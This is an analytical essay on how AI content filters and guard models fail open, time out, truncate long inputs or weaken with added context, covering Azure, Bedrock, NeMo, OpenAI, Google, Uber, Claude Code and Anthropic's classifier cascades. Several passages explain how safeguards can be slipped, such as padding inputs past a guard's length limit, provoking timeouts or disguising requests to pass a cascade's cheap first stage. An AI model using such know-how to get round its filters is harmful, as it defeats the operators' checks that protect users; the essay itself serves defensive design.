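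1. A company's application sends a prompt to Azure.
2. Classification models rate the prompt for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, each as "safe", "low", "medium" or "high". Optional classifiers look for other problems, such as attempts to talk the model out of its rules.
3. If a rating reaches the level that the customer's settings block, Azure returns an error instead of an answer.
4. If the prompt passes, classifiers rate the model's answer in the same way.
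5. Azure delivers an acceptable answer. It withholds an unacceptable one and gives "content_filter" as the reason the text ended.

Microsoft's filter doesn't check all traffic. It exempts audio models such as Whisper, which transcribes speech. For agents, which can use outside tools, it can check each tool call and the tool's reply, but only if the customer has set this up. If a customer gives an agent its own filter settings, they entirely replace the underlying model's settings, so any check missing from the new settings doesn't run.

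When Microsoft's content filter is "down or otherwise unable to complete the operation in time", the request completes without filtering. The response still carries status code 200, which means success, and gives an ordinary reason for the end of the text, such as reaching the maximum length. The only sign that filtering failed is an error in the filter results with the message "The contents are not filtered", which Microsoft advises developers to check for.

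The overview describes this failure for the model's answers but not for prompts. It doesn't give the filter's time limit or estimate how often the filter exceeds it, so a customer who wants to know the skip rate has to count the errors.

An outsider has less control over whether Azure's filter is skipped than over soft fail in browsers, where an attacker on the network could block the response to a revocation check. Azure's filter runs inside Microsoft's own service, so a user would have to wait for an outage or slow the filter down, perhaps with an unusually long input. It is hard to say how difficult slowing it down would be without knowing the time limit.

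### Where the error appears

Microsoft has kept the same rule since at least October 2024, when *Content filtering* said that the request "will still complete". The name of the field that holds the error has changed, though. In 2024 the error went into "content_filter_result", while the ratings from a successful check of an answer went into "content_filter_results". Microsoft still documented the singular name for the error in November 2025, but by April 2026 its documentation used the plural for both.

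It is unclear whether Azure's responses changed or Microsoft only corrected the documentation. A developer who wants to catch every skipped check should look for the error in both fields.

*Azure OpenAI Content Filter Result is always content_filter_error* (henry_coding101, 2025), a January 2025 post on Microsoft's forum, contains a real unfiltered response. The developer had found that the filter did not recognise a Cantonese word for wrist-cutting, and had added the word to a blocklist. The list blocked the word in prompts but not in answers. In the posted answer, the singular field held the error, the plural field was empty, and the text had ended normally. Code that read only the plural field would have missed the error. The ratings for the prompt were all present, so only the output filter had failed.

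That answer was harmless because the model had taken the word to mean clapping. Another user suggested checking the list's search pattern, adding more variants of the word, and turning on detailed logs. The first two can't help if the filter isn't running, but the logs might.

According to the post's title, the error "always" appeared, which suggests a lasting fault rather than a temporary overload. If Azure had failed closed, the developer's application would have stopped answering, making the fault obvious. Saltzer and Schroeder make this argument for fail-safe defaults.

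### Showing text before checking it

Chat applications usually stream an answer, which means they display it while the model is still writing. In its default mode, Azure collects a chunk of text, runs the filter on it, and then either releases the chunk to the application or stops with an error. As long as the filter is working, users see only text that has passed.

Customers who find this too slow can choose the asynchronous filter, which Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes as adding "zero latency". Azure sends each token immediately and runs the filter in the background. The stream stops when the filter finds a violation, but Microsoft guarantees only that the warning will come within about 1,000 characters of the offending text.

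A thousand characters is roughly 170 words. Many chat answers are shorter than that, so a user may see all of a harmful answer before the warning arrives. In Microsoft's example, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude". The opening words are sent unchecked, and the filter later flags 991 characters as protected material.

The customer's application then has to remove any flagged text already on the screen, using the start and end positions given in each message from the filter. The messages also show how far the filter has checked, so the application can identify text that is still unchecked.

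Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft promises to defend customers against copyright claims over a model's output, but that promise might not cover text that the asynchronous filter flags as protected material after delivery.

Removing text from the screen helps a user who didn't want to see it, such as someone who asked an innocent question and got a violent answer. It does much less against a user who wanted the text, because they can copy it before it disappears. It does nothing if the application has already read the text aloud or passed it to another program.

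The asynchronous filter eventually checks every answer, so by a simple count its skip rate is zero. But it can only cut a violation short after some of it has reached the user. An auditor who measured only the share of answers checked would see no difference between the synchronous and asynchronous modes.

Microsoft recommends the default mode for uses such as customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries. It recommends the asynchronous filter where speed is critical, the application can remove text and other safety controls are in place. Its examples are internal developer tools and creative writing assistants. This advice seems sensible, but Microsoft used to do more to enforce it. Microsoft (2023) introduced the asynchronous filter in November 2023 as "an exclusive feature for approved, trusted customers", and it still required approval in October 2024. By April 2026, any customer could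 turn it on.

Developers may turn on asynchronous filtering simply because streaming feels slow. *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, a help page for the widely used AI SDK toolkit, says some users solved the problem by switching the content filter from "Default" to "Asynchronous Filter". The page also offers a function that smooths out how the text appears. If the only complaint is that text arrives in bursts, that function is the better first step because it leaves the filter unchanged.

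### Defaults at other vendors

Amazon's filter for the AI models in its cloud, Bedrock Guardrails, offers the same two modes. According to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*, the default mode checks each chunk before sending it. In asynchronous mode, Amazon blocks the rest of an answer as soon as it finds inappropriate content, but it states no limit like Microsoft's 1,000 characters. Asynchronous mode also can't mask sensitive information, such as by replacing a phone number with a placeholder. Masking is of little use once the user has seen the information.

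NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails is a toolkit for adding checks to language models. When it streams an answer, its default settings split the text into chunks of 200 tokens and send each chunk before checking it, according to NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output*.

OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents, also favours speed. By default, it starts the check on the user's input at the same time as the model. OpenAI's *Guardrails* warns that the model may already have run tools by the time the check finds a problem. This can be worse than showing a few sentences too early, because a tool might, for example, cancel a customer's order before the check finishes.

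Developers can make the model wait for the check, and OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends this when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. Developers can also add a check that runs before every use of a particular tool. Some built-in tools don't support this, including the one that runs commands on a computer, which is one of the tools most in need of a check.

Vendors also differ on what happens when a check fails altogether rather than finishing late. In OpenAI's separate Guardrails library, if a check fails to run, the default is to continue and report that the check found no violation. An application that uses only that result can't distinguish a failed check from a clean message. OpenAI's *Quickstart* gives an invalid model name as one possible cause, so a typo in the settings could disable a check until someone notices. A developer can choose to get an error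 instead, but OpenAI still documented continuing as the default in February 2026.

OpenAI calls the default "Fail-Safe Mode" and the stricter option "Fail-Secure Mode". Saltzer and Schroeder used "fail-safe" to mean the opposite, refusing by default. A developer who knows the older meaning might leave the default in place, thinking it was the cautious choice.

Google's cloud platform also lets text through unscreened when customers use the Model Armor filter with Gemini models and the filter is unavailable. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* lists three triggers: Model Armor is temporarily unreachable, it has an internal error, or Google doesn't offer it in the region where the platform is running. Google says these cases "can occasionally expose unscreened prompts or responses", though the third could affect every request in a region. If the filter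 is available in the region but the customer's settings for it don't exist there, the request fails with an error.

Promptfoo, which makes tools for testing AI applications, points out in *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* that a normal answer doesn't prove that Model Armor did any screening. It advises customers to turn on Google's logs and count skipped checks separately from clean results.

Some customers reach Model Armor through a gateway called LiteLLM, which by default rejects a request when the filter has an error, according to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*. LiteLLM also blocks attachments it can't scan, such as a file supplied only as a link, unless the customer allows them. Moving an application from one route to the other therefore changes what happens in an outage, even if the filter and its rules stay the same.

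### How much time a check takes

*Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) cites measurements showing that guard models take from 4 to 1,430 milliseconds to check each turn, depending on the model. A gateway with a one-second time limit would skip the slowest of these checks on nearly every turn, so a designer should measure how long the guard takes before setting the limit.

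Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, argue that real-time applications usually need to respond within 100 milliseconds, while existing safeguards often add 250 to 900. Their own guard model runs on the operator's machine and gets its speed from being small. These are the times from the two papers:

| Check | Time per request |
|---|---|
| Khatri and colleagues' probe inside the model | Under 1 ms |
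| Reflex-Guard | 37.6 ms |
| Llama Guard 2 | 255 ms |
| SafeDecoding, which steers the model while it writes | 723 ms |
| Network delay alone for a cloud moderation service | 100 to 300 ms |

Each paper promotes its own faster method, and all of these times depend on hardware, so they are more useful as orders of magnitude than as a ranking.

When checks run one after another, the delays add up. Khatri and colleagues write the total wait as

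*L* = *T*(prompt filter) + *T*(model) + *T*(response filter) + 2*T*(network)

If two filters took 255 milliseconds each and two network delays took 100 milliseconds each, the safeguards would add 710 milliseconds to the model's own time. When the prompt filter runs alongside the model, as in OpenAI's Agents SDK, the two together take only as long as the slower one. If the model needs a second to produce anything, a 255-millisecond prompt filter then adds no delay. The application can still avoid showing anything unchecked if it holds back the model's text and tool calls until the filter has finished.

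The same method can't hide the response filter's delay, because the filter needs text to check. When an answer is streamed, filling the buffer may take longer than running the filter. A model that writes 100 tokens a second takes two seconds to fill a 200-token chunk, while Llama Guard 2 takes about a quarter of a second to check a request. A faster guard model would therefore reduce the delay only slightly. Smaller chunks would reduce it more, but they give the filter less context, so it may miss a harmful sentence that is split between chunks.

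NVIDIA found that, with its checks in place, users waited a mean of 0.55 seconds for the first token with streaming and 3.68 seconds without. The difference is large enough to explain why designers want to stream, but it overstates the delay caused by checking, because without streaming the user also waits for the model to finish the whole answer.

Faster checks would weaken the case for exemptions. Khatri and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether a prompt is harmful from the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta. The probe runs alongside the model and adds almost no delay. On one set of test prompts, it scored 83.5% on a measure that combines false alarms and misses, compared with 77.3% for Llama Guard 3. But they tested it on only one model and left out prompts written to deceive safeguards. Using a probe also requires access to the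 model's internals.

Reflex-Guard caught 95.9% of harmful prompts in its makers' tests. But to catch one kind of disguised prompt, they had to lower the blocking threshold from 0.25 to 0.03, which is likely to cause more false alarms. A designer who chooses a small guard to avoid timeouts may let fewer messages through unchecked but wrongly block more of them.

### Failing open or closed at 99.9% availability

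Suppose a service handles one million requests a day and its filter works 99.9% of the time. About 1,000 requests a day then go unchecked if the filter fails open, or are refused if it fails closed, even though nearly all of them are harmless.

If one request in 10,000 is harmful, the 1,000 requests that go unchecked each day will include a harmful one about every ten days. A working filter that catches 85% of harmful requests would miss about 15 a day. For this service, failing open adds very few harmful requests to those the filter already misses. Failing closed would turn away about 10,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it stopped.

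The choice can change with the users. Let *p* be the share of requests that are harmful, *H* the harm done by answering one of them, and *C* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Failing closed is better when

*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*

If 1 in 10,000 requests is harmful, refusing all requests while the filter is off makes sense only if answering a harmful request is at least about 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. If 1 in 100 is harmful, the threshold falls to about 100 times. The real thresholds are somewhat higher, because the model itself refuses some harmful requests even without the filter.

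A tool that helps employees draft emails should probably fail open, because employees have little reason to misuse it, a bad draft does limited harm, and an outage stops people working. A public chatbot that children use should probably fail closed, even though this will annoy some users. A service for people in distress needs more care, because an error message could itself do harm. When its filter fails, it could show a prewritten message with a crisis line's number, which needs no filtering.

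The case for failing closed is stronger for actions than for text, because some actions can't be undone. For agents that do authorised cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to check each sensitive action before it runs and to "fail closed if review times out or becomes unavailable". This is stricter than the default in its Guardrails library, but the two are compatible if the library's typical user is building a chatbot.

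The figure of 1,000 a day is also an average, and failures may not be spread evenly. An availability of 99.9% allows almost nine hours of downtime a year, which could come all at once. A service that fails open would then handle about 365,000 requests in a row without a filter. People could notice and tell others, which would raise *p* while the filter was off. Failing closed for nine hours would also be very disruptive. An operator might reasonably let requests through during scattered failures but start refusing them, or at least the riskier kinds, once an outage has lasted several minutes.

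Scattered failures can also be exploited, because someone can keep trying. If each request has an independent 0.1% chance of going unchecked, a person who sends 1,000 requests has a 63% chance of getting at least one through unchecked. But the filter would catch most of the others, and that many blocked prompts from one account are easy to spot. Microsoft monitors Azure for patterns of abuse separately from the filter, which should help detect these attempts.

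Having two filters helps only if they fail at different times. If the prompt filter and the response filter are each down 0.1% of the time, independently, about 2,000 of every million requests miss at least one check, but only about one misses both. If both filters run on the same server and go down together, about 1,000 requests miss both.

Unlike failing closed, Azure's design lets each customer decide what to do with an unchecked answer, because it delivers the text together with an error. But a customer who never looks for the error will use unchecked text without having chosen to. A setting like LiteLLM's, which refuses unchecked requests unless the customer changes it, would offer the same choice and also protect customers who don't read the documentation.

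An application that does look for the error can hold the answer back and run a second check instead of refusing the request immediately. One user in a thousand then waits longer. If the second check also fails 0.1% of the time, independently of the first, the application has to refuse only about one request a day. This doesn't work with the asynchronous filter, because the application must have the whole answer before showing any of it.

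## Safety checks with a limit on input length

A filter can run normally and still leave most of a long message unchecked. Meta designed the guard model Llama Prompt Guard 2 to look for attempts to override the instructions of its Llama 3 and Llama 4 models. The guard model's documentation, also titled *Llama Prompt Guard 2*, gives its window, the most text it can take in at once, as 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words. The models it protects can take in far more.

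### Why guard models have short windows

A guard model has to be fast and cheap because users wait for it and the operator pays to run it on every message. Prompt Guard comes in versions with 86 million and 22 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), while Llama Guard 3 has 8 billion. Prompt Guard generates no text and only labels its input "benign" or "malicious".

Like most language models, Prompt Guard compares each token with every other token, so long inputs take much more computation. An input of 512 tokens has about 262,000 pairs, while one of 10,000 tokens has 100 million, about 380 times as many. Total computation grows less steeply because these comparisons are only part of it, but it still grows faster than the input length. Developers also can't simply raise the limit, because models tend to be unreliable on inputs longer than those they were trained on.

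Main models have long context windows because users want them to process contracts and whole programs. A guard model with an equally long window would have to process each document as well, which would increase both latency and cost.

### Cutting, splitting, summarising or refusing

When an input is too long for a guard, the developer can have the guard read only up to its limit. A guard with a 512-token limit reads about the first 5% of a 10,000-token input, and the rest reaches the main model unchecked. This is an exemption if the designer knew about the cut-off, but a software library can also cut the input without anyone noticing, which is a bug.

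The person who supplies the text controls its length, and so controls whether part of it goes unchecked. An attacker therefore doesn't have to wait for an outage, and *q* in the miss-rate formula is close to 1. The guard could read a randomly chosen part instead of the beginning, which would make the unread text unpredictable. But if it reads 512 of 10,000 tokens, it will find a short harmful passage only about one time in 20.

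The skip rate for such a guard depends on what an auditor counts. Suppose 990 of 1,000 requests are 200 tokens long and ten are 10,000 tokens long. The guard runs on every request, so an auditor who counts runs would find a skip rate of zero. An auditor who counts requests that were only partly read would find 1%, and one who counts unread text would find almost a third, because the ten partly read requests are so long.

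Meta recommends splitting prompts that exceed the guard's length limit into segments and scanning them in parallel. A 10,000-token input makes 20 segments, and with enough hardware, checking them all takes about as long as checking one. Because the guard checks each segment separately, it can miss a harmful request that is split across two segments or that makes sense only with context from pages earlier.

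Overlapping the segments helps the guard catch passages that would otherwise be split at a boundary. If each segment starts 256 tokens after the previous one, any passage of up to 256 tokens appears whole in at least one of them. This takes 39 segments instead of 20, and the guard still can't check the first page together with the last.

Splitting also increases false alarms. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless segments and the errors are independent, it will flag about 18% of harmless 20-segment documents. To get back to 1% per document, the designer has to lower the rate per segment to about 0.05%, usually by raising the threshold for an alarm, which makes the guard miss more harmful segments. Real errors are probably not independent, since a document that triggers a false alarm in one segment may well trigger another in the next, so 18% is likely too high.

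Another model can summarise the input so that the guard reads only the summary, but the guard then misses anything the summary leaves out. OpenAI's notes about earlier warning signs in a user's conversations are similar summaries, though ChatGPT itself reads them. In more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the notes at 4.93 out of 5 for safety relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. These are good scores, but a model trained for safety reasoning wrote the notes, and a general-purpose summary might leave out a sentence that the guard needs to judge the input.

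Summarising is safer if the main model also sees only the summary. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, does this with most web pages it fetches. According to Anthropic, a separate model call reads the page, and Claude receives its answer instead of the raw text. Anything left out can't influence Claude. This method works for looking up a fact, but not for a task that needs the exact wording, such as editing a contract.

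Finally, the system can refuse any input that is too long for the safety check. This keeps unchecked text from reaching the main model, but people with legitimate long documents get no answer.

### Uber's limit of 4,096 tokens

*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes how Uber handles inputs that are too long for the guard on its customer-facing agents. The guard checks each request before the agent sees it and each answer before the customer sees it. It compares both with a list of what the agent is for, so that a ride-booking assistant doesn't give medical advice.

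Customers wait for both checks, so Uber wanted at least 90% of guard calls to finish within 100 milliseconds. Three features of the design help:

- The guard writes a single token, "allow" or "block", so nearly all its time goes on reading.
- About 93% of what it reads is the same instructions and policy each time, and the server reuses its earlier work on that part.
- Anything over 4,096 tokens is rejected before it reaches the processor that runs the model.

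The limit applies to 2.1% of production traffic. In a sample of 23,738 prompts, 86% were under 1,000 tokens. Rejecting the few long prompts early keeps them from slowing down the rest.

In a test on one processor at loads of 5 to 50 requests a second, the median call took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and 90% of calls finished within 57 to 61 milliseconds. The slowest 1% took at least 77 milliseconds at the lowest load and 104 at the highest. These times exclude time spent on the network and in the rest of the application.

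Pal and colleagues do not say whether the application refuses a message that the guard rejects for its length or passes it to the agent unchecked. On Uber's own benchmark, the guard wrongly approved 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked. If the application passed oversized messages to the agent, the miss rate would rise to about 6.7%, assuming harmful messages were as likely to be oversized as any others. Every harmful message that someone deliberately made too long would also reach the agent.

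If the application refuses oversized messages instead, it may turn away more harmless customers than the guard wrongly blocks. Uber reports that the guard wrongly blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions in production, and 2.1% of traffic is over the limit. Refusing still seems right for an agent that books rides, since few customers need 4,096 tokens to request one, and the application could ask them to send a shorter message.

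The benchmark gives little evidence about long messages below the limit. Its longest message has 152 words, or about 200 tokens, so the guard's accuracy on a 3,000-token message could be quite different.

Uber's time budget also affected which model it could use, and therefore how well the guard judges short messages. Pal and colleagues compared five models that Uber could run on its own servers:

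| Model | Harmless messages approved | Attacks wrongly approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-30B | 96–99% | 7% | 150 ms |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B (chosen) | 99–100% | 15% | 95 ms |
| Qwen3-8B | 85–93% | 7% | 170 ms |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77–84% | 12% | 168 ms |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 49–67% | 11% | 81 ms |

The chosen model's median latency here is about four times its median in the later load test, so the two tests probably measured different set-ups. Qwen3-VL-30B wrongly approved half as many attacks as the model Uber chose, but it was too slow. Uber had a second reason to reject it, because it also blocked slightly more harmless messages. Counting only skipped checks would miss the extra attacks approved because of the time budget, since the guard does check those messages.

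### Text that a guard reads but judges less reliably

A longer window lets a guard read more text, but the extra text can change its judgment. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which software looks up documents related to a user's question and adds them to the prompt.

She and colleagues took 6,795 harmful queries from seven existing test sets and found the five most relevant English Wikipedia passages for each. Five guard models then judged each query twice, once alone and once with the passages. Three were versions of Llama Guard, and the other two were OpenAI's open models GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which the researchers had instructed to act as guards. The passages were harmless, so a reliable guard should have given the same verdict both times.

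To test the guards on answers, She and colleagues had eight language models respond to the queries with the passages included, producing 54,179 answers. The guards judged each answer with and without the passages.

| | Queries | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts that changed, average | 10.9% | 8.4% |
| Range across the five guards | 3–24% | 5–15% |
| Changes from right to wrong | 72% | 64% |

The 64% comes from 150 changed verdicts that the researchers labelled by hand, so the true share could easily be several points higher or lower.

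The net effect on misses is more informative than the 72%, which makes the harm look greater than it is. All the queries were harmful, so a guard that catches most of them already gets most verdicts right, and even random changes would usually be for the worse. For Llama Guard 4, the worst case, about 24% of verdicts on queries changed and 90% of those changes were for the worse. It therefore newly missed about 22% of the harmful queries and newly caught about 2%.

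Length was probably not the main cause of the changed verdicts. A single passage was enough to change many verdicts, and adding more usually changed only a few others. When GPT-oss-20B judged answers, for example, 12.4% of its verdicts changed with one passage and 15.5% with eight. But extra passages made some guards more permissive. Among Llama Guard 4's changed verdicts on queries, the share that went from right to wrong rose from 55% with one passage to 95% with ten. The tests with eight or more passages excluded Llama Guard 2 because most of the prompts no longer fit its context window.

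Four of the five guards changed fewer of their verdicts on answers when random Wikipedia passages replaced the relevant ones, perhaps because unrelated text is easier to ignore. The results on queries were mixed.

In tests, asking the guards to reason for longer and telling them about the added context each helped only marginally. An application can avoid part of the problem by having the guard judge the user's query without the documents. It should still check the documents separately, since an attacker may have planted instructions in them.

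This weakness differs from an exemption because the guard reads the text and returns a verdict, and nobody decided that queries with documents should get less protection. The logged skip rate would be zero, so an operator could find the problem only by testing the guard on known cases with and without added text.

### Long conversations

OpenAI admitted in August 2025 that its model's safeguards weaken in long conversations. This isn't a deliberate exemption either, and it affects the main model rather than a separate guard. Long conversations would contain more failures even if the safeguards never weakened. If each answer independently had a 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe answer would be about 5% in a conversation with five answers and 63% in one with 100. In the weakening OpenAI described, the chance for each answer also rises as the conversation grows. To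 tell the two effects apart, a tester has to compare the failure rate per answer early and late in a conversation.

By October 2025, OpenAI had retrained ChatGPT's default model to recognise distress better and begun moving sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones. It had also added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, which may help even if the model doesn't improve.

In May 2026, OpenAI reported progress in handling warning signs, both within a single conversation and across several. In tests across conversations, safe responses improved by 52% in cases where someone might harm others and by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm. These percentages are hard to interpret without the starting rates. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

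The progress has not been steady. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a safety report from August, describes tests in which a simulated user holds an extended conversation with the model and responds to what it writes. OpenAI then counts the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. On self-harm, these were the scores:

| Model | Messages that complied |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 81.6% |
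| GPT-5.5 Instant | 83.9% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 90.1% |

From June to August, the share of messages that broke the rules rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI called the increase statistically significant but saw no rise in undesirable responses when it tried the model with real users, and said it would investigate the difference. The simulated conversations are deliberately difficult, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures. Still, the increase suggests that a fix made through training can be partly lost in the next model, so developers need to repeat these tests with every release.

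### The order of permission rules in Claude Code

Claude Code can run commands on a developer's computer, so a safeguard that fails on a long input may let through an action rather than a sentence. Developers can write rules about which commands it may run. Anthropic's documentation says that Claude Code applies them in this order:

1. If a deny rule matches, Claude Code blocks the command.
2. If an ask rule matches, it asks the user to confirm.
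3. If an allow rule matches, it runs the command without asking.

The first matching rule applies, however specific the other rules are. If a developer denies all of a program's commands and also allows a harmless one, Claude Code still blocks the harmless command. This is inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from accidentally overriding a deny rule by adding an allow rule later. In Manual mode, Claude Code also asks about commands that match no rule, unless they belong to a built-in set of read-only commands.

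The software that runs Claude, not the model itself, enforces these rules, so a long conversation can't weaken them as it can weaken safety training. However, a deny rule checks the text of a command, and it may miss a program that can be started in more than one way. Anthropic advises developers who need a firm boundary to use a sandbox, which restricts what any command can access, however it is worded.

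One line can combine several commands. A deny or ask rule applies to the whole line if it matches any of them, but the line runs without a prompt only if every command is allowed. Claude Code therefore has to split the line into its commands before checking it against the rules, which takes more work for longer lines.

IT Brief's *Claude Code flaw leaves deny rules vulnerable in long workflows* (April 2026) reports that a performance limit on checking long commands weakened Claude Code's deny rules. Past the limit, Claude Code asked the user for approval instead of blocking commands that the rules prohibited.

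It is unclear how Anthropic fixed this flaw. Yagub Rahimov, chief executive of the security company Polygraf AI, told IT Brief that Anthropic already had a fix internally but had not yet released it. According to the current documentation, Claude Code in Manual mode always asks about commands of more than 10,000 characters, because they are too long for it to analyse. This may not be the change that fixed the flaw.

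### Asking a user who isn't there

Asking the user is a compromise between failing open and failing closed, and it works only if someone is there to answer. Many companies run coding agents unattended in automated pipelines that build and test software. Some of these pipelines approve every request automatically, so changing a rule from "deny" to "ask" effectively changes it to "allow". Gidi Cohen, chief executive of the security company Bonfy.AI, told IT Brief that this turns a supposed block into "a soft suggestion".

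Let *a* be the probability that a dangerous command is approved when Claude Code asks for permission. A working deny rule blocks every command it matches, so asking instead raises the miss rate for those commands from zero to *a*. That probability may be small when a careful developer answers, but it is 1 in a pipeline that approves everything. The tool's designer can't know *a* because it depends on each customer's setup.

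Even a user who is present may not be much help. People who see many prompts start approving them without reading, and Anthropic lets users pre-approve safe commands partly to reduce this fatigue. Long commands are even less likely to be read carefully. A command of 10,000 characters is about as long as 1,700 words of ordinary text, which would take about seven minutes to read and longer to understand. Claude Code would ask the user to review it because it was too long for software to check. Uber's test cars had a similar weakness, because they relied on the operator in the emergencies that the software handled worst.

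A deny rule also records a decision that someone has already made, perhaps a security team rather than the developer who sees the prompt. If the software can't finish checking a command against such a rule, the prompt should at least show that the check was incomplete. Otherwise, the prompt looks like a routine request.

Claude Code has other modes that work when no user is available to approve actions. In "dontAsk" mode, it denies any call that would otherwise need a prompt. This suits an unattended pipeline, although a build may fail because nobody thought to allow a harmless command. In auto mode, now the usual starting mode for interactive sessions, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place, and explicit deny and ask rules still apply. This avoids relying on a user who may be absent or tired of prompts, but the reviewer is itself a guard model, so long or distracting inputs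 could make it less reliable too.

Refusing is probably the better default for commands that are too long to check. A person with a 10,000-token contract may have no shorter version, but a coding agent can usually split a long command into several short ones and submit them separately. Each is then short enough to check against every deny rule, and splitting the command adds only a little time.

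## Cheap first-stage checks and backup models

A company that can't afford to run a good guard model on every message can run a cheap one on all of them and the good one only on the messages it flags. In this arrangement, called a cascade, most messages skip the better check.

Anthropic built a cascade to stop Claude from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes its design and how it held up against paid attackers. The classifiers are named after the "constitution", a set of written rules that Anthropic uses to generate their training data.

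### What each stage reads

Anthropic's previous system used one classifier for the prompt and another for the answer. Some attacks got past it because the answer looked harmless to a classifier that hadn't read the prompt. Anthropic then tried a single classifier that reads both together. This halved the rate of serious breaches but cost 50% more to run, so Cunningham and colleagues put a much cheaper check in front of it:

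1. While Claude writes, a probe scores its internal activity at each token. A running average smooths the scores, so one odd token doesn't raise an alarm.
2. If the score stays below a threshold, the user gets the answer and the second stage never runs.
3. If the score passes the threshold, a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reads the prompt and the answer.
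4. The system combines the two scores, giving the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. If the result is too high, it refuses.

The probe adds almost no computation because it reads internal activity that Claude produces anyway. For a mid-sized open model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

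Anthropic tested the system on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, from December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal.

Cunningham and colleagues compared four systems. They counted an attack as a serious breach if it got answers to more than five of eight questions about such weapons, each at least half as detailed as an unprotected model's answer.

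| System | Relative cost | Serious breaches per million attempts | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 100% | 19 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 9 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 9 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of probe and classifier | 3.5% | 5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth as much computation as the single classifier. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, it would add roughly 1% to the computation Claude Opus 4 uses, compared with 23.7% for the original classifiers.

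Anthropic also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in that original version. The drop is only about a third when measured against Anthropic's later version of the same design, which refused 0.073% of queries. The final system also refuses slightly more queries than the cascade before it.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

Let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the shares of harmful cases that the two stages catch, *c*₁ and *c*₂ their costs per case, and *f* the share of all cases that the first stage passes on. If the stages' errors are independent, then:

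share caught = *r*₁ × *r*₂

cost per case = *c*₁ + *f* × *c*₂

Suppose the first stage catches 98% of harmful cases using 1 unit of compute per input, the second catches 95% using 50 units, and 5% of traffic goes on to the second. The cascade catches 0.98 × 0.95, or 93.1%, of harmful cases and uses an average of 1 + 0.05 × 50, or 3.5, units per input. Running the second stage on everything would catch 95% and use 50 units per input. The cascade therefore uses 93% less compute but misses 6.9% of harmful cases instead of 5%.

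With catch rates this high, it matters little whether the two stages' misses are independent. The cascade catches 95% of cases if the second stage misses every case that the first one misses, and 93% if they never miss the same case.

The compute formula also explains why Anthropic replaced its first stage. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first was about a third the size of the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. With *c*₁ = 1 and *c*₂ = 3, the total is 1.3, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, as Cunningham and colleagues also report. Passing on less traffic could have saved at most the other 23%, so a larger saving required a first stage that used less compute, which the probe did.

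Skipping the second stage accounted for only part of the earlier saving in compute. The cascade of two classifiers used 5.4 times less compute than the single classifier, but a factor of three came from using a more efficient second-stage model. That leaves a factor of about 1.8 for everything else.

### Getting past the first stage

The second stage can't catch a message it never receives. If someone disguises harmful requests well enough to cut *r*₁ from 98% to 50%, the cascade in the example catches only 47.5% of them, and a better second stage would barely help. In the miss-rate formula, *q* is now the chance of fooling the first stage, which is usually the weaker one.

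The main answer is to set the first stage to raise an alarm very easily. A false alarm there uses some computing time but doesn't cause a refusal, and Anthropic compares it to escalating a request to a manager. In the example, doubling the share of requests passed on from 5% to 10% raises the computation from 3.5 to 6, still far below 50. If *r*₁ rises to 99.5% as a result, the cascade catches 94.5%, almost as much as the second stage alone.

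A low threshold helps most against attacks that resemble known ones. In the two-classifier cascade, Anthropic set the first classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks in its own test data, but an attack that uses a new method might still score below that threshold.

Anthropic argues that the probe is harder to fool than an ordinary classifier because attackers can manipulate what Claude writes more easily than its internal activity. When Cunningham and colleagues tested the probe alone on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attackers, roughly 1.4% of attacks succeeded. Those attackers weren't trying to evade the probe, so the test gives little evidence about people who adapt to it. The probe also keeps scoring until the answer ends, which probably matters more, because a disguise that works in the prompt may fail once Claude starts to answer.

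The probe and the classifier also tend to make different mistakes, so their combined score is more accurate than either alone. This improves the final decision only for exchanges that the probe sends to the classifier.

According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI's first stage for GPT-5 is instead a fast classifier that looks for a topic, such as biology, and passes any matches to a second classifier that uses more compute. To get past the first stage, an attacker has to hide the subject as well as the intent, but the second stage has to process a lot of ordinary homework questions.

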